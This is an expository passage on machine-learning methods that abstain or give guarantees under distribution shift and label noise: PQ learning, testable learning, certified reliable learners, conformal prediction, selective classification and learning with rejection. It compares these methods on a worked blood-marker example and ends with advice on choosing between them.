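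To prove that few accepted inputs are wrong, note that the target function agrees with $h$ on the training data, because both fit it perfectly. If $h$ mislabelled more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs and the algorithm accepted them, the target function would be the kind of hypothesis the algorithm searches for, so the search could not have ended. The algorithm also never rejects a training input, and a standard sampling argument shows that it therefore rarely rejects new draws from $P$.

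Because it tolerates some errors, the method can work where elimination cannot. On the two facing arcs, for example, an error-free learner must reject every new point. For straight lines in the plane, with 100,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem limits rejections on $P$ to about 5.5% and errors on $Q$ to about 10.9%, with 95% probability. In general, the required sample size grows as $d/\varepsilon^2$, rather than roughly $d/\varepsilon$ when the populations are the same, and they prove that the larger sample size is unavoidable for some classes.

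In a small experiment, a classifier trained on handwritten lower-case letters was tested on a mix of lower-case and capital letters. A simple version of the method, which ignores the training labels, was highly accurate and rejected mostly capitals.

The guarantee is an average over the new population, so it doesn't certify any one prediction. It also bounds errors as a share of all inputs, so the selective error, which is the error rate among accepted inputs, can be much higher. Like the certificates, it assumes one target function in the class labels both populations. If the best hypothesis is wrong on a small share $\eta$ of each population, no method can in general reduce errors and rejections together below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$.

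### The computational cost of PQ learning

Each round of Rejectron runs ERM on conflicting labels, which is inefficient even for linear separators. Kalai and Kanade's *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) requires only a "reliable" learner, which tolerates noise while avoiding one kind of error, such as false positives.

The Slice-and-Dice algorithm splits the inputs by whether $h$ labels them positive or negative. Within each part, it trains classifiers to recognise inputs that clearly come from the new population, and it rejects those inputs. The split is necessary. For example, if the training inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the new inputs also include $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, no line through the origin separates the new pair from the old one, because opposite points always fall on opposite sides. But once $h$ has split the four points into two halves, a line through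 the origin can separate the old point from the new one in each half.

Kalai and Kanade also prove that an efficient PQ learner would give an efficient reliable learner, so the two tasks are equally hard. Both appear to be harder than ordinary learning. Rules of the form "positive if all of these conditions hold" are easy to learn without a shift, but an efficient PQ learner for them would solve a long-standing open problem about learning rules that join several such lists of conditions with "or".

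Efficient algorithms exist if the training inputs have a known, well-behaved distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gives one for linear separators and Gaussian training inputs. The algorithm removes regions where almost all the inputs would be rare under the Gaussian, then fits a polynomial to the training data. Its running time grows as $d^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$, where $d$ is the number of measurements per input, whereas earlier methods took time exponential in a power of $d$.

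### Accepting or refusing a whole test set

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023), the learner either rejects the whole new population or returns a classifier that labels every input in it. Any classifier it returns must have an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on the new population, and the learner must return one if the inputs have the same distribution as in training. Both conditions may fail with a small probability. The method assumes nothing about the new inputs, but needs training inputs from a known kind of distribution, such as a Gaussian.

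One test for distribution shift computes the average of each measurement over the new inputs, the average product of each pair, and so on up to products of $k$ measurements. If any average is far from its value under the training distribution, the learner refuses to label the new inputs. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training data and uses its sign as the label. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the averages match, two polynomials that are close on the training distribution are also close on the new one. The method works for classes whose hypotheses fit closely between two polynomials of low degree.

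The number of averages grows quickly. With 20 measurements there are about 10,600 for $k = 4$ and 30 million for $k = 10$. For linear separators with Gaussian training inputs, combining this test with a check on how many new inputs fall where the training data leave the label uncertain takes time $d^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$. Other classes are much harder. Suppose the inputs are $d$ yes-or-no symptoms, and adding a symptom never changes "ill" to "healthy". When the training and test data have the same distribution, known methods learn such rules in time exponential in roughly $\sqrt{d}$, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner with a test of this kind needs time exponential in $d$.

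Even when the learner accepts, its guarantee in the agnostic setting depends on $\lambda$, the lowest total error, on the old and new populations together, of any single hypothesis in the class. The learner can guarantee an error rate only on the order of $\lambda$, plus $\varepsilon$, and no learner can do better in general. The learner cannot check $\lambda$, because computing it takes labels from the new population. A clinic with a faulty analyser could therefore pass the test and still get many wrong labels.

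The 2023 tests can refuse a whole population because of a tiny shift, which is drastic if only a few inputs are unusual. Goel and colleagues also give tests that accept any population whose total variation distance from the training population is at most on the order of $\varepsilon$.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict a number. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth sigmoid units, the running time is polynomial if the training inputs are bounded and their distribution is not dominated by rare extreme values. For networks with more general units, the bound on running time is exponential in $k^{1.5}/\varepsilon$, where $k$ is now the number of units in the first hidden layer, so it is astronomically large even for 100 units. The new inputs can be arbitrary, but the paper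 proves that some limit on the size of the new labels is necessary.

A learner can accept or refuse a whole test population, or it can decide about each input separately. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that these tasks are equally hard if the training distribution can be anything. They do this by turning any learner of the first kind into one of the second. When the learner refuses a population, it can tell samples of that population from training samples, which gives a weak rule for telling single inputs apart. The algorithm combines many such rules to divide the inputs into regions. It uses the learner's classifier where the learner accepts, and abstains where almost all inputs are test inputs. Regions with almost no test inputs can get any label, since mistakes there hardly matter.

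Efficient testing is therefore unlikely for linear separators without assumptions about the training inputs. The same paper shows that a learner can avoid this obstacle if it can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the new population. It then learns linear separators efficiently and decides for each input whether to abstain, whatever the two distributions are. A doctor might be able to say whether an imaginary patient with given blood values would be ill, but an image constructed by a program may not look like any real cell, so an expert may be unable to label it.

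## What do the four methods say about the same data?

In the blood-marker data, no training patient has a level between 0.498 and 0.501. Suppose the true threshold is 0.5005 and training produced the rule "positive from 0.499 upward". Both thresholds fit all 1,000 training points, but the trained rule is wrong for patients from 0.499 up to 0.5005, who make up 0.15% of evenly spread inputs. A patient at 0.4995 is healthy, but the rule labels them positive.

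### Clean labels

The robustly-reliable learner abstains on the 0.3% of patients between 0.498 and 0.501, including the one at 0.4995. The trained rule is right about half of them, but the training data don't show which half.

Suppose conformal prediction gives a label a score of 0 if it agrees with the trained rule and 1 if it doesn't. Among 999 calibration patients, one or two will typically disagree with the rule. With a 95% target, the threshold is the 950th smallest score, which is 0, so every patient gets a set containing only the rule's label. These sets are right for 99.85% of patients, well above the target, but always wrong for patients at 0.4995. Raising the target to 99.9% doesn't help, because the threshold is then the largest of the 999 scores. A single disagreement makes the program return both labels for every patient, and about 78% of calibration sets contain at least one.

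The result changes if a label's score is instead the patient's distance from 0.499, counted as negative if the label agrees with the rule and positive if it doesn't. At 95%, the program returns an empty set for roughly the 5% of patients closest to 0.499, and all its one-label sets are correct. It no longer gives a wrong label at 0.4995, but it also gives no label to many patients whom the rule labels correctly. The conformal guarantee is 95% with either score.

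A selective classifier with a 1% error target accepts every patient. If the rule mislabels two of 1,000 calibration patients, the binomial upper limit on its error rate is about 0.6%. The rule would still meet the target with four errors, and about 98% of calibration sets contain four or fewer.

Chow's rule also accepts everyone if the model assigns a probability of 1 to each label it predicts, since the estimated chance of error is then zero, which is below any positive rejection cost $c$. Its average cost is 0.0015. With $c = 0.2$, the robustly-reliable learner has an average cost of 0.0006, because it makes no errors and abstains on 0.3% of patients. On these data, it has the lower average cost whenever $c$ is below 0.5.

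More data could certify the label at 0.4995. By Blum and colleagues' reasoning, one negative training patient between 0.4995 and 0.5005 would be enough, and a random sample of about 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of including one. A selective classifier needs about 3,000 accepted calibration patients with no errors to certify an error rate of at most 0.1%, and even then it could be wrong about every patient at 0.4995.

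### Noisy labels

Now suppose that 10% of labels are wrong at every marker level. In the training data, the errors affect 20 of the 200 patients with marker levels between 0.5 and 0.7, and 80 of the other 800. No threshold fits these data perfectly, so the elimination learner has no hypotheses left and cannot certify any prediction.

The robustly-reliable learner can still certify the patient at 0.7. A threshold just above 0.7 disagrees with the 180 positive labels between 0.5 and 0.7 and with the 80 wrong labels elsewhere, which makes 260 errors, compared with 100 for the true threshold. The formula from Balcan and colleagues therefore gives "positive" with $\eta = 0.260 - 0.001 = 0.259$. The label is correct if at most 259 examples are corrupt. The noise accounts for 100 of these, so the label is still correct if an attacker altered up to 159 others.

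As with clean labels, a doctor can check a shorter proof. If at most 100 training labels are wrong, 101 positive records between 0.5 and 0.7 are enough.

Yet the label recorded for a new patient at 0.7 will be negative one time in ten. The other three methods are calibrated or trained on recorded labels, and they give quite different answers:

- **Conformal prediction at 95%** returns both labels for everyone. About 100 of the 999 calibration patients disagree with the rule, so the 950th smallest score is 1. At 85%, the sets contain one label each, and that label matches the recorded one about 90% of the time.
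- **Selective classification with a 5% error target** accepts nobody, apart from a small chance of an unrepresentative calibration sample. The error rate is about 10% at every marker level, so rejecting some of the patients doesn't reduce it.
- **Chow's rule**, with correctly estimated probabilities, rejects everyone at $c = 0.05$ and accepts everyone at $c = 0.2$, because the chance of error is always 10%.

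The even noise makes these answers all-or-nothing. In real data, some inputs are usually easier than others, so the acceptance rate falls gradually as the error target gets stricter. When Geifman and El-Yaniv lowered their error target on CIFAR-10 from 5% to 1%, the share of test images accepted fell from 96% to 79%.

### The true rule or the recorded label?

The certificate at 0.7 is compatible with the other methods' refusals because it concerns the target function, while their guarantees concern the label observed for a new patient.

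Which of these guarantees a doctor needs depends on why the labels are noisy. If clerks mistyped 10% of the diagnoses, the patient at 0.7 is ill, and a guarantee about the next clerk's entry is of little use. But if one patient in ten at this level is healthy for a reason that nobody measured, a doctor who treats this patient has a 10% chance of treating a healthy person. In that case, the certificate establishes the general rule but not this patient's diagnosis.

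*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) notes that a conformal guarantee from noisy calibration data holds only for the noisy labels, but that if the noise is well behaved, the sets will often contain the true label at least as reliably. In the example, the one-label sets at 85% contain the recorded label about 90% of the time and the true label 99.85% of the time.

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, tested conformal prediction with noisy labels on CIFAR-10 photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated with one person's label for each photograph, and about 5% of these labels differed from the majority's. With a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the majority's label about 93% of the time, because the extra disagreement had made the sets larger.

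Other kinds of noise can have the opposite effect. In a simulation with ten classes, Einbinder and colleagues relabelled examples of the rarest class as the most common one, and coverage of the true labels fell. They note that this can happen in medicine, where annotators may mistake a rare abnormal case for a normal one. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) also finds that noise can make coverage either too high or too low.

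A user who knows only an upper limit on the share of wrong labels can restore the guarantee by raising the coverage target by that share. With 10% wrong labels and a 95% target, the raised target would be 105%, which is impossible, so the program has to return both labels.

Knowing how the noise arises helps much more. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to recover the threshold that clean labels would have given if the noise rates are known. In the example, if the rule is wrong about a share $d$ of true labels, it disagrees with a share $0.1 + 0.8d$ of recorded ones. A disagreement rate of 10.12% therefore implies that $d$ is 0.15%. With 999 calibration patients, sampling error adds about two percentage points of uncertainty, so one-label sets could meet a 95% target for the true labels. But this calculation only works if label errors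 are equally common at every marker level.

### The assumptions side by side

The table describes the standard version of each method. "Certificate" means the robustly-reliable learner in the realizable setting.

| | Certificate | Conformal prediction | Selective classification | Learning with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A label and a tolerated share of corrupt data, or an abstention | A set of labels | One label or an abstention | One label or an abstention |
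| What is guaranteed | The label is the target function's | The set contains the observed label at least $1-\alpha$ of the time | The error rate among accepted predictions is at most $r^*$ | The average cost is near the lowest possible, if training succeeds |
| What the probability is over | No probability involved | The calibration data and the new example | The calibration data, for a limit on the error rate over new inputs | The training data, for a limit on the average cost over new inputs |
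| Assumption on the distribution | None for correctness | Exchangeable examples | Independent draws, with new inputs from the same distribution | Independent draws, with new inputs from the same distribution |
| Assumption on the model class | It contains the target function | None | None | None for Chow's rule with true probabilities; otherwise the class limits how low the cost can be |
| Extra data or knowledge | An upper limit on corruption | A calibration set, with at least 19 examples for 95% | A calibration set, with at least 59 accepted examples for a 5% limit at 95% confidence | A cost for abstaining, and new labelled examples to measure the average cost |
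| Computation | One ERM run per label for each new input | One sort of the calibration scores | One sort, and a binomial calculation per threshold tested | Training a rejector, or estimating probabilities |
| How failure shows | Sometimes as training errors; otherwise only when a certified label proves wrong | Too many sets miss newly observed labels | Too many accepted predictions prove wrong | The average cost on new labelled examples is too high |

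Versions of the same method can require very different amounts of computation. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, note that split conformal prediction only has to sort the calibration scores once, after training. In their full conformal version, which compares each example with its nearest neighbour, the number of distances computed for a single prediction grows with the square of the number of examples.

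The certificate's assumption about the hypothesis class also has an exception when identical inputs recur. Blum and colleagues show that $b+1$ correctly labelled copies of the new input certify its label for any class, where $b$ is the corruption budget. If the budget is 100, a program that has seen 201 patients with exactly the same measurements as the new one can always certify the label, because at least 101 of them are correctly labelled. This still requires the measurements to determine the label, and exact repeats are rare when each patient has many measurements.

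### Which guarantees can be converted?

A certifying learner is also a selective classifier. If a developer accepts only labels whose certificates cover the possible corruption, the selective error is zero as long as the certificates' assumptions hold. Balcan and colleagues describe their model as a broad generalisation of El-Yaniv and Wiener's perfect selective classification. The learner can also produce prediction sets by returning the certified label where it has one and every label elsewhere. These sets always contain the target function's label. In the noisy example, however, the accepted predictions would disagree with 10% of recorded labels.

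The conversion doesn't work in reverse, because an average doesn't determine where the errors fall. Barber and colleagues show that a stricter average target can guarantee coverage for every group above a certain size. To guarantee 95% coverage for the 0.15% of patients whom the trained rule gets wrong, the overall target would have to be 99.9925%. Conformal prediction would then need over 13,000 calibration patients to avoid automatically returning every label. Even with that many, the sets based on the trained rule would almost certainly contain both labels for everyone, because the rule's error rate is 20 times what the target allows. A single marker level has probability zero, so no average target below 100% guarantees coverage there.

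A developer can turn conformal prediction into a selective classifier by accepting one-label sets and abstaining on all others, as *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) observes. Rabanser describes a looser rule for problems with many classes, which also accepts larger sets up to a chosen size.

For two classes, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues work out the error rate among one-label sets. An empty set always misses the true label and a set with both labels never does, so the one-label sets must account for all the remaining misses:

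$$\text{error rate of one-label sets} = \frac{\alpha - P(\text{empty set})}{P(\text{one-label set})}.$$

The formula is exact for a version that breaks ties between scores at random and receives each true label before making the next prediction. With a fixed calibration set, the result also depends on how representative that set is. For more than two classes, the right-hand side is only an upper limit, because a prediction set with several labels can also omit the true one.

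In the noisy example with a 95% target, breaking ties at random would give about half of the patients one label and the other half both. The formula then gives an error rate of $0.05/0.5 = 10\%$ for the one-label sets. Who gets a single label is random, so the abstentions don't reduce the error rate.

If 1,000 new patients get 10 empty sets and 600 one-label sets at a 95% target, the formula gives an estimated error rate of $(50-10)/600$, or 6.7%. The formula partly answers an objection from Mehrtens and colleagues, who describe two systems with equal coverage but very different shares of one-label sets. It gives error rates of 11% and 100% for these systems, so a user could tell them apart without new labels.

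Mehrtens and colleagues are still right that conformal prediction doesn't let the user set this error rate directly. The user can try different values of $\alpha$, but some acceptance rates may be impossible to achieve. On one dataset, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues never got one-label sets for more than about 40% of inputs.

Converting a selective classifier's output to prediction sets is simpler. The program returns the predicted label when it accepts an input and all labels when it rejects one. With a selective error of 5% and an acceptance rate of 60%, the sets miss the observed label for 3% of all inputs. Sets for rejected inputs never miss, so a certified limit on the selective error also limits how often the sets miss.

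Franc and colleagues proved that a penalty for abstaining, a limit on the selective error and a minimum acceptance rate all lead to the same kind of rule. Converting one into another, however, requires knowing the distribution. In the noisy example, the system accepts every patient if the penalty is above 0.1 and rejects every patient if it is below 0.1. If a developer instead requires the system to accept half of the patients, it can accept any half, because the selective error is always 10%.

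### Choosing a method

Certificates suit decisions in which one wrong answer would be very damaging and the user has good reason to believe in a small hypothesis class. A plausible example is a medical decision based on a single blood marker, where risk is known to rise with the marker's level. Certificates are also the natural choice if somebody may have tampered with the training data and the user can bound how much. For images and text, nobody can name a hypothesis class that is both credible and small enough, so the user will usually have to settle for a guarantee that holds only on average.

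If a person will examine the case anyway, a conformal set can show which possibilities remain. This is most useful when there are many labels and a follow-up test can distinguish between them.

Selective classification suits a system that must handle some cases without human review, because its guarantee covers exactly the predictions that nobody will check. The developer needs enough calibration data for the part of the population the system accepts. Mehrtens and colleagues found that rejecting more images eventually lowered the accuracy they could guarantee, because too few accepted images remained to estimate it. On the tissue images, they needed far more calibration data to show any gain from rejecting more than 40%.

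Learning with rejection is the better choice for minimising total cost when the costs are known, for example when every abstention leads to a laboratory test with a fixed price. Franc and colleagues note that the cost is hard to set when errors and abstentions are measured in different units, such as patients harmed and hours of a specialist's time. A developer who can't compare the two may find it easier to choose an error limit.

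A system could also combine methods by certifying the labels it can, then applying a selective classifier to the remaining inputs, with a threshold calibrated on other inputs that couldn't be certified. In the clean example, only 0.3% of patients would remain, so a random sample of 100,000 patients would provide about 300 for calibration. The trained rule mislabels about half of them, so the selective classifier would need a confidence score that separates its correct labels from its wrong ones.
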